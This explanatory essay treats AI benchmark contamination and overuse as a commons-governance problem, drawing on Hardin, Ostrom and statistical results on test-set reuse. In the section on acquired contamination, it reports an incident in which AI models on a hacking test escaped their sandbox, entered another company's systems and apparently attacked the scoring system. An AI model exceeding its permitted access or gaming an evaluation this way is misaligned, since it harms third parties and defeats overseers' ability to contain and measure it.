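# Benchmark contamination and overuse as a problem of governing a shared resource

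## Benchmarks, contamination and shared resources

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard for everyone else, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. In other benchmarks, a model must repair a faulty program or break into a practice computer system, and a script checks the outcome. The questions or tasks used for scoring are called the test set. Developers should not train a model on the test set or tune the model to it, for the same reason that schools don't hand out exams in advance. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score.

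Some benchmark makers publish the whole test set, so that anyone can run it. Others withhold the questions or the answers. A hidden test set needs a custodian, meaning a person or body that keeps it, runs the models on it and reports the scores.

Developers use benchmark scores to decide which version of a model to keep, and then to advertise it. Buyers rarely have time to try a dozen models on their own work, so they start with the highest-scoring ones. Researchers cite scores as evidence that a new method works. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators can use benchmarks to help decide whether a general-purpose model is capable enough to carry extra legal duties. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that claims about model performance already inform decisions about patients, defendants and applicants. Developers have a reason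 to game scores because a lead of a point or two can bring customers, investment and press coverage, and a point is often much easier to gain through some trick in preparing for the test than by improving the model.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models genuinely improve. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, their scores bunch near the ceiling and no longer distinguish the models, which researchers call saturation. Contamination and adaptive overfitting do a different kind of harm because they produce scores that still look informative but are wrong.

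### Leaked answers and lucky picks

Contamination occurs when a model gets information about a test's answers by some means other than the ability being tested. Angulo and colleagues compare it to two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. An examiner cannot tell them apart by their marks. Detecting the difference is even harder with AI models, because outsiders usually cannot inspect what a model was trained on.

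Suppose a model can answer 60% of a 1,000-question benchmark unaided, but its training data included a web page with 200 of the questions and their answers, and it reproduces all 200. If it also answers 60% of the remaining 800 correctly, it gets 680 right and scores 68%. A rival with a true ability of 65% and no leak scores 65% and ranks below it. In general, if *a* is the true ability and *c* the leaked share, the score is *a* + *c*(1 − *a*). The same leak adds eight points for a model at 60% but only two for a model at 90%, so a leak that reaches every model raises the scores of weaker models most and narrows the gaps between scores.

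Adaptive overfitting raises scores even without a leak, because developers keep choosing whatever does well on the same test set. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, each able to answer 70% of questions of the relevant kind, and tries them all on a test set of 200 questions. Luck alone moves each score by about 3.2 points in either direction (the standard error, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200)). If these errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be almost 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, at about 76%. The developer keeps that version and publishes its score, but on 200 new questions the same version would score about 70%.

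Real versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so their luck is partly shared and the gain is smaller than six points. A longer test also shrinks the gain. With 2,000 questions, the same search would yield about two points. But developers do not stop after one round. They alter the winner and test again, and this process is called "adaptive" because earlier scores guide the next attempt. None of this requires dishonesty, since most engineers would consider picking the best-scoring version part of doing the job properly.

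### Five routes for contamination

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedy fails to stop it. They identify five routes by which answer information can reach a model. Four occur in training, where the information can concern the test question, the material behind the question, the event that later settled the answer, or the general pattern to which the question belongs. The fifth occurs during the test itself.

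In *direct* contamination, the training data includes the test question itself, word for word, paraphrased or translated. This typically happens when a web crawl collects a public benchmark. Developers can search their training text for runs of words that match the test, but this search misses reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model, small for the time, to the level of GPT-4. Questions cannot cause direct contamination while they remain private.

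*Derivative* contamination occurs when a model has trained on the material that the question writers used. For example, a private benchmark in clinical genomics might draw its questions from case reports published on the web. Even if no outsider has seen the questions, a model that has trained on the reports can produce the right gene by recalling the report, without weighing any evidence. Angulo and colleagues consider this endemic in fields such as medicine, law and cybersecurity, where somebody has to document an answer publicly before a test can rely on it. They recommend tracking where each question comes from and writing questions that require combining several sources.

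Questions that ask for a prediction are open to *temporal* contamination. For example, a question might give the evidence available in some earlier year and ask which gene will turn out to cause a disease. If the model's training data run past the discovery, it can recall the result instead of predicting it. Checking the question's sources does not reveal the problem, because they all predate the discovery. To avoid it, the question has to concern something still unsettled when the training data end.

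Even a newly written question can follow an old template, which is the *distributional* route. Angulo and colleagues point to models that do well on new arithmetic word problems but fail when someone renames the people, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. This is the hardest of the five routes to define, because practising on many similar exercises is also how people legitimately learn arithmetic. They say the distinction depends on what the test claims to measure, and they set no universal threshold. They ask the person reporting a score to choose a family of harmless alterations in advance, run the test with and without them, and publish the difference in scores. They treat a difference larger than chance as evidence of this kind of contamination, but not as proof.

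The last route, *acquired* contamination, occurs during the test, when a model with access to files or the web finds the answers. A software project's history may still contain the fix that the model is supposed to write, or a web search may turn up the benchmark with its answer key. In an extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them, and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the attack targeted the scoring system. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safety settings for those runs, and Angulo and colleagues draw no conclusion from this one case about how often such incidents happen.

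Acquired contamination also shifts responsibility. A benchmark's authors can say something about what was public when they released it. They cannot vouch for a run that somebody else carries out two years later with web access switched on, so whoever publishes the score has to record the conditions of the run. (Few do, and none of the 38 documents in the same team's audit addressed all five routes.)

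Angulo and colleagues draw their main claim from this scheme: a hidden test set closes only the direct route. A custodian can keep the questions secret but cannot control the case reports, the later discovery, the thousands of similar exercises on the web, or what a model does during a run on somebody else's machine.

The claim that hiding a benchmark prevents only direct contamination is partly true by definition. Angulo and colleagues class a leak in training as direct contamination if hiding the benchmark would have prevented it, so hiding necessarily prevents that kind of training leak and no other. The examples add evidence that the other routes occur. The claim is also slightly too strong. A model cannot find an answer key by web search if the key has never been on the web, so a test set that stays hidden also prevents some acquired contamination, though it does not stop leaks through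 stray files or broken enclosures.

Adaptive overfitting is not listed separately among the five. Hiding the questions does not prevent it if the custodian keeps returning scores that developers can choose from.

### Hardin's pasture

A developer who lets leaked test answers into the training data, or who tries fifty versions of a model and publishes the best, keeps the whole benefit of the higher rank, while everyone who relies on the test can trust it a little less. Economists and ecologists know this problem well, mostly from the example of herders grazing cows on a shared pasture.

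In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, the central passage of a 1968 article in *Science*, the American ecologist Garrett Hardin asks the reader to picture a pasture open to all, a scenario he took from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Each herdsman considers what he would gain from one more animal. He receives all the proceeds when he sells it, so his gain is nearly +1. The extra animal also overgrazes the land, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so his loss is only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and Hardin concludes that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

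Hardin gives only rough magnitudes, and taken literally they do not quite produce a tragedy, because a gain of 1 and a total damage of 1 leave the group no worse off. The damage has to exceed the gain. Suppose *n* herdsmen equally share a damage of *D* from each additional animal. The owner benefits whenever 1 − *D*/*n* is positive, that is, whenever *D* is smaller than *n*. The group loses whenever *D* is larger than 1. When *D* is between 1 and *n*, every herdsman therefore has a reason to add an animal even though the group loses by it. With ten herdsmen and a damage of 3, one additional animal leaves its owner 0.7 better off and the group as a whole 2 worse off. If all ten add one, each of them ends up 2 worse off. The range of *D* that creates this problem widens as *n* grows, which matters for a benchmark that a whole industry uses.

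Hardin grants that an open pasture may work for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and cattle below what the land can support. The trouble starts when those checks disappear. For the crowded American national parks, he considers selling them off, or keeping them public and rationing entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. He does not list letting visitors work out rules among themselves. He calls all the options he lists objectionable but says that society must choose among them.

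### Ostrom's correction

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, spent much of her career studying the option that Hardin left out. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she examined shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems whose users had made their own rules, some of which had lasted for centuries. These are common-pool resources, which means that it is hard to keep people out and that what one user takes is no longer there for the others. Economists call the second property subtractability. It is debatable whether benchmarks are subtractable in this sense.

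Ostrom corrected Hardin by distinguishing the resource from the rules around it. Hardin's pasture is open access, where anyone may come and no rule limits what they take. A governed commons is also shared, but it has members, limits and some means of enforcing those limits. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) identifies the old error as treating open access as the only form of shared ownership, and includes benchmarks among the resources that communities might govern as commons. In a later text on the website of The Garrett Hardin Society, Hardin wrote that, to judge from his critics, his "weightiest mistake" had been to leave out the word "unmanaged".

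The first case study in *Governing the Commons* is Törbel, a village in the Swiss canton of Valais. According to Swissinfo's *The Swiss mountain village that inspired a Nobel Prize and digital governance*, the village's farmers made a contract on water and pasture use in 1483, and clear rules have covered the common meadows, forests and water channels ever since. Outsiders could not send cattle to the summer pastures, the number of animals per villager was limited, and members had to do a share of the work each year.

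*Economic governance* (2009), the Nobel Prize's public summary of the work for which Ostrom shared that year's economics prize, describes a larger-scale comparison, based on satellite images of grasslands in Mongolia and neighbouring parts of China and Russia. In the mid-1990s Mongolian herders still largely moved their animals with the seasons under traditional group arrangements. China and Russia had imposed state collectives and permanent settlement, and their land was heavily degraded. China had split much of its grassland into private plots in the 1980s, but the degradation continued. Conditions in the three areas were similar at first, which makes the comparison fairly strong, although the countries differed in many ways besides their grazing rules. The summary also warns against concluding from Ostrom's finding that management by users is always preferable, since the failure to privatise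 shared oil pools in Texas and Oklahoma caused enormous waste in the 1930s.

Ostrom first tried to find the specific rules that successful groups had in common. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalls spending weeks on reading and statistics without finding a pattern, because the rules differed from place to place. She then looked for more general features that the long-lived systems shared and the failed ones lacked. She found eight and called them design principles.

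| Design principle | In plain words | For a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it. | Written rules define the test set and say who may submit models. |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | Rules suit local conditions, and those who take also contribute. | Developers who test most pay most towards writing and checking new questions. |
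| Collective choice | Most people who live under the rules can help to change them. | Developers and users of the scores have a say in the submission rules. |
| Monitoring | Users, or people who answer to them, watch the resource and one another. | Accountable reviewers look for leaks, count submissions and read records of test runs. |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and grow with repetition and seriousness. | A first breach earns a public note, and repeated breaches lead to removal from the leaderboard. |
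| Conflict resolution | Disputes get a quick, cheap hearing close to home. | A developer can promptly contest a score or a charge of contamination. |
| Recognition of the right to organise | Governments do not challenge the users' right to make rules. | Public authorities let developers and custodians agree on common testing rules. |
| Nested layers, in large systems | Small bodies handle local matters and larger ones handle what links them. | Each custodian runs its own test, and a wider body sets standards across benchmarks. |

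Several of these features address a difficulty that the pasture story leaves out. Making and enforcing rules takes work, and everybody benefits from good rules whether or not they helped, so each user is tempted to leave the job to others. Ostrom describes rule-making and enforcement as second and third dilemmas on top of overgrazing. According to the standard theory, people who cannot solve the first dilemma should not be able to solve the others, but some do. In laboratory versions of the problem, people overused the resource when they decided anonymously and could not communicate, as the theory predicts, but not when they could talk face to face.

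Ostrom's field evidence suggests that many people will restrain themselves if they believe that most others are doing so too. Boundaries, monitoring and light first penalties help sustain that belief. The light penalties puzzled Ostrom at first, because she knew the argument that punishment must outweigh the profit from an offence, and in many of the systems that lasted, the first fine was far too small for that. She came to see the fine mainly as a way to let the offender know that others have noticed and to let everyone else know that somebody is watching.

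Keeping users' benefits in proportion to their contributions can matter more than good engineering. In Nepal, farmers shared water from crude dams of stone, mud and wood, which needed constant repair. Farmers near the source depended on the labour of those further down, so they left them enough water. The government and foreign donors replaced some of these dams with concrete ones that needed no such upkeep. The upstream farmers then no longer needed help and took more than their share. According to the Nobel Prize summary, total harvests were frequently higher around the crude dams.

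The principles have held up reasonably well in the field. Michael Cox, a graduate student, coded 33 papers in which other scholars had checked the principles against their own cases. Ostrom reports in Ingram and Hong that 24 of the papers, or 73%, supported the principles moderately or strongly, and that one strongly rejected them. The most practical criticism was that aid projects often drew clear boundaries on paper that users could not defend against outsiders. Two of the critics wanted the boundary principle to include the ability to defend the boundary. Ostrom limited the principles to explaining why some arrangements last once they exist. Other conditions, such as group size and how much members depend on the resource, affect whether people organise in the first place. She did not want anyone to use the principles as blueprints, and the cases in the papers Cox coded were forests, pastures,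 irrigation systems and inshore fisheries.

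## Does a benchmark fit the theory of shared resources?

Anyone can copy a benchmark, unlike a forest or a fishery. A thousand developers can download GPQA Diamond, and all 198 questions will still be there for the next one. At first sight, then, using a benchmark doesn't deplete it, whereas grazing ruins Hardin's pasture because the grass one cow eats is no longer available to the others.

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) sorts goods by two properties: how much one person's use reduces what is left for others, and how hard it is to keep people out. Common-pool resources rank high on both. Food and cars also get used up, but a seller can easily withhold them. Peace and weather forecasts are public goods because it is hard to exclude anyone from them and use does not deplete them. Ostrom also lists knowledge as a public good. A benchmark is a set of questions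 and answers, which is a kind of knowledge, so under her scheme it looks like a public good, and the theory of overgrazing would not apply to it.

### What use takes away

Leaks deplete a benchmark's power to separate ability from familiarity with the questions. Suppose two models can answer 65% and 60% of a 1,000-question benchmark unaided. The expected gap of 5 points is about 2.3 times its standard error, so a reader can be fairly confident which model is better. If half the questions leak to both models and they answer all of those correctly, their expected scores rise to 82.5% and 80%, and the gap falls to 1.6 standard errors, the same as on a clean test of 500 questions. A leak that reaches every model equally therefore weakens the comparison as much as removing the leaked questions would. It is worse if the leak reaches only some models, because a weaker model can then outscore a stronger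 one.

This is still an odd kind of subtraction, because a test that one developer has trained on still works for everybody else's models. The harm to rivals is less direct. Readers compare their honest scores with an inflated one, and readers who cannot tell which scores are honest will sensibly discount them all. The questions themselves get worse for uninvolved developers only when people post worked solutions on the web and the next crawl carries them into everyone's training data.

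Developers mostly use up a benchmark's capacity for believable comparisons, and only partly its stock of questions. That seems close enough to grazing on a shared pasture for the theory of shared resources to apply.

A second, hopeful difference from the pasture is that running a finished model on a benchmark once and publishing the score does almost no damage, whereas grazing itself wears down the pasture. Developers damage a benchmark by training on its questions and by repeatedly using its scores to choose among versions of a model. Ordinary use even adds value, because a score means little without others to compare it with.

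Linåker and Runeson (2022), in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common*, made a similar observation about three projects that share road images, alarm data from a research facility and Swedish job advertisements. They argue that people who manage a natural commons have to limit consumption, whereas open data projects have to attract users and contributors, because copying is free and the labour of upkeep is scarce. A benchmark falls between the two cases, because its makers want as many people as possible to measure with it but want nobody to train on it.

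The emphasis on upkeep goes back to a 2007 argument by Charlotte Hess and Ostrom, which Garrido-Merchán summarises. They argued that knowledge can be a commons even though copying it takes nothing from anyone, because the systems that store it and the people who curate it and track its origins have limited capacity. Garrido-Merchán applies this to benchmarks, which are free to use but subtractable in maintenance, since "an unmaintained benchmark becomes contaminated". On this view, a benchmark counts as governed if it has contribution rules, accountable maintainers and a way to retire contaminated questions, and as open access if nobody has maintained it since publication.

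This explanation is only partly right, because contamination comes from training on a benchmark, not from neglecting it. Maintainers can only replace the material that others have contaminated. When maintainers are scarce, too little goes into the resource, whereas contamination means that too much is taken out. Most real commons have both problems (an irrigation canal can silt up and can also run dry), but more money helps with the first and restraint with the second.

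Garrido-Merchán also rates evaluation as weak on graduated sanctions. The community can do little about free-riders short of shunning them, and well-resourced users benefit most from a popular benchmark while contributing least to its upkeep. He bases these ratings on his own reading of the literature and calls them a map and not a measurement.

### Who the users are

The makers of a benchmark choose how hard it will be to exclude people from it, whereas keeping fishers off the open sea is hard whatever anyone decides. Once the makers publish the answers, they can't take them back. If they withhold the test set, a custodian can easily turn people away, and the benchmark moves towards what Ostrom calls a private good, which is somebody's property and wears out with use. Exclusion then fails only in limited cases, such as when a custodian has to send the questions to a developer's own servers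 to get a model's answers.

It is unclear who counts as a user of a published benchmark. Some developers run it, some tune their models to it, and others collect the test set unintentionally when they crawl the web for text in bulk. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) note in *BetterBench* that benchmark makers can include a canary string, a unique run of characters that lets developers find and remove the test data, but cannot make anyone look for it. They call preventing contamination a shared responsibility of benchmark makers and model makers.

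A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture does so knowingly, whereas a developer whose careless crawler collects test data is more like a factory owner whose smoke drifts over the pasture. This matters for remedies because Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, separate pollution problems from consumption problems and expect different arrangements to suit each. An agreement not to tune on a test would not prevent accidental scraping, but a common standard for filtering training data might. In *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom’s Principles to Data Commons Governance*, Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues (2021) suggest weighing intent and harm when setting penalties, which would at least treat careless developers differently from cheats. Nobody has tested this advice on benchmarks.

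Buyers, researchers and regulators rely on the scores but never handle the questions, and they bear much of the loss from contamination. In Törbel, by contrast, the villagers who might have overgrazed the summer pasture were the same people whose cows would have gone hungry. Hardin also assumes that the herdsmen share all the damage among themselves. If most of the damage from contamination falls on outsiders, developers as a group may gain more than they lose. They would then have no reason to agree on limits, and self-government would not stop the industry from shifting the harm to its customers.

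The damage also reaches developers if buyers stop believing benchmark scores altogether, because an honest developer then loses an easy way to prove that its model is good. But trust takes time to erode, and by then the developer who inflated its scores may have won the customers.

### Whether the resource can renew itself

Pasture grows back if herders leave it alone, but a benchmark doesn't recover on its own once its questions leak. A developer can make an old test informative again for the next model by filtering the training data well, but paraphrases and source documents get past the filters. In practice, somebody has to write new questions to renew the benchmark.

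If a fixed share *d* of the sound questions leaks each year and writers add *W* new ones, the stock of sound questions settles at *W*/*d*. A benchmark of 1,000 questions that loses 30% a year and gets no replacements has 343 sound ones left after three years. With 150 new questions a year, it settles at 500, and it needs 300 a year to stay at 1,000. Writers also have to make the replacements harder as models improve, so each one probably takes more work to write.

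The groundwater basin that Ostrom studied on the Californian coast early in her career is a better comparison than the pasture. Water producers there pumped out more than nature put back, and seawater seeped in. Nobody could see the water level from the surface. As Ostrom recounts in the Nobel lecture, the producers argued over who was to blame in court and in the monthly meetings of a private water association, and they went to the legislature and the voters for a special district to replenish the basin. Benchmarks are similar in that their decline is hard to see, the contamination comes from outside, and replenishing them costs money.

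Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria on a scale from 0 to 15, and treated an average of 10 as reasonably good. Maintenance averaged 9.6, just under that mark, but the maintenance criteria cover matters such as whether anyone checks that the code still runs and whether users can send feedback. A benchmark could do well on all of them without ever replacing a question. MMLU, a very widely used test of academic knowledge, had the lowest overall score of the 24, at 5.5, against 11.0 for GPQA, so in this case popularity did not lead to good upkeep.

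### How well the principles hold up in the field

If a benchmark is roughly a common-pool resource, Ostrom's design principles are worth trying on it only to the extent that they work elsewhere. Her team screened more than 500 case studies for ones that recorded enough about the users, their rules and the state of the resource, and ended up with 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and 11 had no organisation. In every self-organised system, users had set boundaries and rules for sharing out the resource, and had active monitoring with local penalties. The team found no case of the "grim trigger" that theorists often assume, in which one breach ends all cooperation for good.

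The irrigation figures may be weak evidence that farmers run systems better than governments do. Of the 25 systems run by farmers, 18 (72%) performed well. For the 12 run by governments, Ostrom gives a success rate of 40% but also says that seven performed well, which would be 58%. If the count is right, the farmers' lead is 14 percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few systems.

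The review by Cox and colleagues is the fuller version of the count Ostrom cited in Ingram and Hong's volume. It covers 91 studies, which the reviewers rated from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical papers averaged only 2.33. Much of the criticism therefore came from argument rather than fieldwork.

They also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures where the description allowed, and recorded whether each principle was present. They split three of the eight principles in two. The table shows how many cases had each principle, out of those with information on it.

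| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundary around users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundary around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
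| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap, quick conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every principle is more common in the successful cases than in the failures. The difference is largest for monitors who are accountable to the users and for benefits that match contributions. Graduated sanctions have moderate support. In a study of three Indian forest communities, all had rules for such penalties, but only the successful one strictly applied them. For benchmarks, this suggests putting more effort into accountable monitoring than into designing a scale of penalties.

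These are correlations, and the evidence for them is fairly soft. A field researcher who has seen a village manage its forest well may be more likely to notice its rules. Many cases had no information on several of the principles. The condition of a resource can also affect which rules people adopt. A study of 95 community forests in India found guards more often where the forest was in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once they see trouble. Cox and colleagues did not analyse any large system that reaches beyond local communities. They think some principles, such as proportional costs and nested layers, could plausibly apply at a larger scale, but they have no data on this.

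### Eight players and a shared pot

Laboratory games address the problem of establishing cause and effect, but they are artificial. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compares talk alone, penalties alone, and the two together. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes the set-up and gives results from the same line of research.

Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens per round to divide between a private account and a shared pot. Tokens in the private account paid a fixed return. Tokens in the shared pot paid well at first but less as the pot filled, and players split the proceeds in proportion to what they had put in. Each took home between $15 and $25 for a session of about an hour. The group earned most when the pot held 36 tokens, but standard theory predicts that selfish players will put in a total of 64.

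Those numbers can be derived as follows. Suppose the pot pays *aX* − *bX*² in total when it holds *X* tokens, and each token kept out earns *w*. The group does best at *X* = (*a* − *w*)/(2*b*). If each of *n* players maximizes their own return and expects the others to do the same, each puts in (*a* − *w*)/(*b*(*n* + 1)). Together they put in 2*n*/(*n* + 1) times the best total, so eight players put in 64 tokens instead of 36. The group's surplus falls to 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of its maximum, which is about 39% for eight players, 89% for two and 8% for fifty.

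In the games with 25 tokens each, players who could not talk did even worse than the theory predicts:

| What players could do (25 tokens each) | Share of possible surplus | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – |
| Fine one another, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines that the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
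| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

In theory, talk should have changed nothing, because nobody enforced the promises and each player still chose in private. Talk also did more than spread information, since players whom another experimenter, Moir, simply told the best joint strategy changed their behaviour for only one round. When players had only 10 tokens each, repeated talk brought groups to 99% of the possible surplus, compared with 34% without it. Ostrom compares these players to farmers felling trees with handsaws, and players with more tokens to farmers using chainsaws. The players with more tokens broke their agreements more often, because they had more to gain.

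Fines without talk left players poorer than no fines at all. Players fined one another too much, some apparently to retaliate against people they suspected of fining them. The last row of the table covers only groups that voted for fines, which may have been more cooperative to begin with, so it needs some caution. But in the row above it, where the experimenters imposed the fines, talk also made fines worthwhile. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a press release on a later experiment in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens, reports the same ordering in its title.

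### What AI developers lack

These games had few players, who all had equal endowments and knew exactly how the pot worked. In the games with fines, each player could see for free what every other had put in. AI developers seldom know what a rival trained on or how many versions it tried before publishing a score. A developer that cannot check whether others are holding back has little reason to do so itself.

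The number of users also makes cooperation harder. Half a dozen leading developers could meet, and might then achieve something like the laboratory result, but the thousands of people and firms who adapt open models and submit them to leaderboards could not. Ostrom likened the games without communication to large, unorganised groups drawing on an international commons, which is a fair description of a public leaderboard's users. Large developers can also overuse a benchmark much faster, since one of them can train and score more versions in a week than a university group can in a year.

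The irrigators and herders whose institutions lasted had nowhere else to go, but a developer whose favourite benchmark loses credibility can quote a different one in its next announcement. Cox and colleagues cite several studies in which dependence on the resource kept users cooperating and links to outside markets weakened cooperation. A survey of 48 irrigation communities in south India, for example, found less cooperation where villages had closer connections to towns and markets. They also report an objection by the political scientists Singleton and Taylor, who argue that Ostrom's cases succeeded because community members were vulnerable to one another, and that this mutual vulnerability produced the design principles. If they are right, an industry of rivals could adopt the same rules and still lack the condition that made them work.

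Developers also rarely write the rules, since many of the benchmarks they use are made by academics and small organisations. This is a weakness under the design principles, but people could change it. The difficulty of seeing the damage seems more serious. Herders can see when their pasture is bare, but developers using a contaminated benchmark see high scores, which look like a sign that nothing is wrong.

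### Other explanations for the loss

Everything so far assumes that benchmarks lose value through overuse. Other explanations are available, and some are simpler.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen without a shared resource or many users. A single developer with a test that nobody else has seen could ruin it by rewarding its engineers for the score. They might produce a model that does well on every question of that format, including new ones, without getting better at the work that the questions stand for. Goodhart's law and the commons theory may both be true. The commons theory adds that nobody stops because each developer gains from continuing while others share the harm.

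Another possible explanation is that a few developers cheat. In that case, most scores would be accurate, and the inflated ones would belong to a handful of models whose makers knowingly trained on the answers or misreported results. The remedy would be to detect and punish cheating, as with doping in sport. The commons theory instead predicts inflated scores throughout the field, from developers who regard themselves as honest.

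In a public goods explanation, the problem is underfunding. Everybody wants sound benchmarks but hopes somebody else will pay for them, so the questions go stale, errors stay uncorrected and the scoring code breaks. Garrido-Merchán's account emphasizes maintenance, which makes it closer to this explanation than to overgrazing. If underfunding is the main cause, restricting use would be a mistake, because heavy use would not be doing the harm.

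Finally, models may have learned to do the task. In that case nobody has abused the benchmark, and the right response to saturation is a harder test. Reuel and colleagues point out that models have saturated some benchmarks within months of release. Either fast progress or an early leak could explain this. Testing the models on new questions of equal difficulty would distinguish the two, because only real ability would carry over.

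These explanations are hard to tell apart because the factors involved tend to vary together. The most popular benchmarks are often among the oldest, and developers have trained and tuned on them the most. Custodians of hidden test sets often write harder questions, too. A comparison is informative only if it holds some of these factors constant, for instance by giving the same models old and new questions of the same difficulty. The table shows what to expect if each explanation were the main one.

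| Main cause of the loss | Secrecy | Number of users | Age | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overuse of a shared resource | Hiding the questions slows the loss, but repeated scoring still wears the test out. | The loss grows as more developers train on the test or tune to it. | Accumulated use matters, so an old test that few have used stays sound. | Small penalties help if users can watch one another and have a say in the rules. |
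| Goodhart's law | Hiding the questions helps little while rewards depend on the score. | One ambitious developer is enough. | The loss begins when the score starts to bring rewards. | Penalties do little, because tuning to a score breaks no rule. |
| Plain cheating | Hiding the answers stops most of it. | Only the number of cheats matters. | A test can fail on the day of its release. | Detection and firm penalties restore trust. |
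| Underfunding of a public good | Hiding the questions delays the decay but adds to the cost. | More users do no harm and could share the cost. | The loss grows with the time since the last upkeep, even under light use. | Penalties do little, while fees and grants do a lot. |
| Models mastering the task | Scores rise equally on hidden and public questions of equal difficulty. | The number makes no difference. | The date of the model matters, and the age of the test does not. | Penalties make no difference. |

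## Mathematical results on reusing a test set

Statisticians and computer scientists have calculated, for idealised developers, how much repeated scoring a test set of *n* questions can take before it wears out. The number of models that developers submit matters much less than whether they let earlier scores guide later submissions.

### Submissions fixed in advance

Suppose developers choose *k* models before anyone sees a score. Each model's score is the share of the test's *n* questions it answers correctly, and its true rate is the share it would answer correctly of all the questions of this kind that the writers might have produced. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that one score differs from the true rate by more than *ε* is at most 2exp(−2*ε*²*n*). The chance that at least one of the *k* scores is off by that much is at most *k* times this bound,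 which is the starting point of Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015). Setting the multiplied bound equal to *δ* and solving for *ε* shows that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, all *k* scores are within √(ln(2*k*/*δ*)/(2*n*)) of their true rates.

With 1,000 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 points for one submission, 6.4 for a hundred, 8.0 for ten thousand and 9.4 for a million. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of submissions, so it only slightly more than doubles between one submission and a million. Shorter tests have wider margins. For the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the margin for a hundred submissions is 14.5 points.

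Publishing only the highest score among *k* variants inflates the reported result. If the variants are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected inflation is *σ* × E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₖ)], where *σ* is the standard error of one score and the second factor is the average value of the largest of *k* independent standard normal numbers. That factor never exceeds √(2 ln *k*). The table gives the inflation in points for models with a true accuracy of 70%.

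| Variants tried | Inflation in standard errors | With 1,000 questions | With 198 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.7 | 10.6 |

If the variants' errors have correlation *ρ*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Some of the winner's lead may also be real. When the variants' true abilities vary as much as their errors do, about half of the winner's lead over the average variant comes from ability.

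The same formula applies to other kinds of noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses it for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers and models get Elo ratings, as in chess. Picking the best of 27 variants, the number of Llama 4 versions tested privately there, would add about 45 Elo points in a sample with a median of 163 matches per model. It would add only about 10 with 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live site. If a single AI judge with a single prompt replaced the voters, the gain with 3,464 votes per model would still be 41, because more votes don't average out one judge's quirks. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce it to 7.

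### A high score from random guesses

Much more can go wrong once a submission depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. Here is a slightly stronger version, on a test of 1,000 yes/no questions.

The attacker fills in 100 answer sheets by tossing a coin and submits them all. The scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), or 1.58 points. The attacker then flips every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so a sheet with 48% becomes a sheet with 52%. A normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean, so the sheets now average 50% plus 0.80 × 1.58 points, which is 51.26%.

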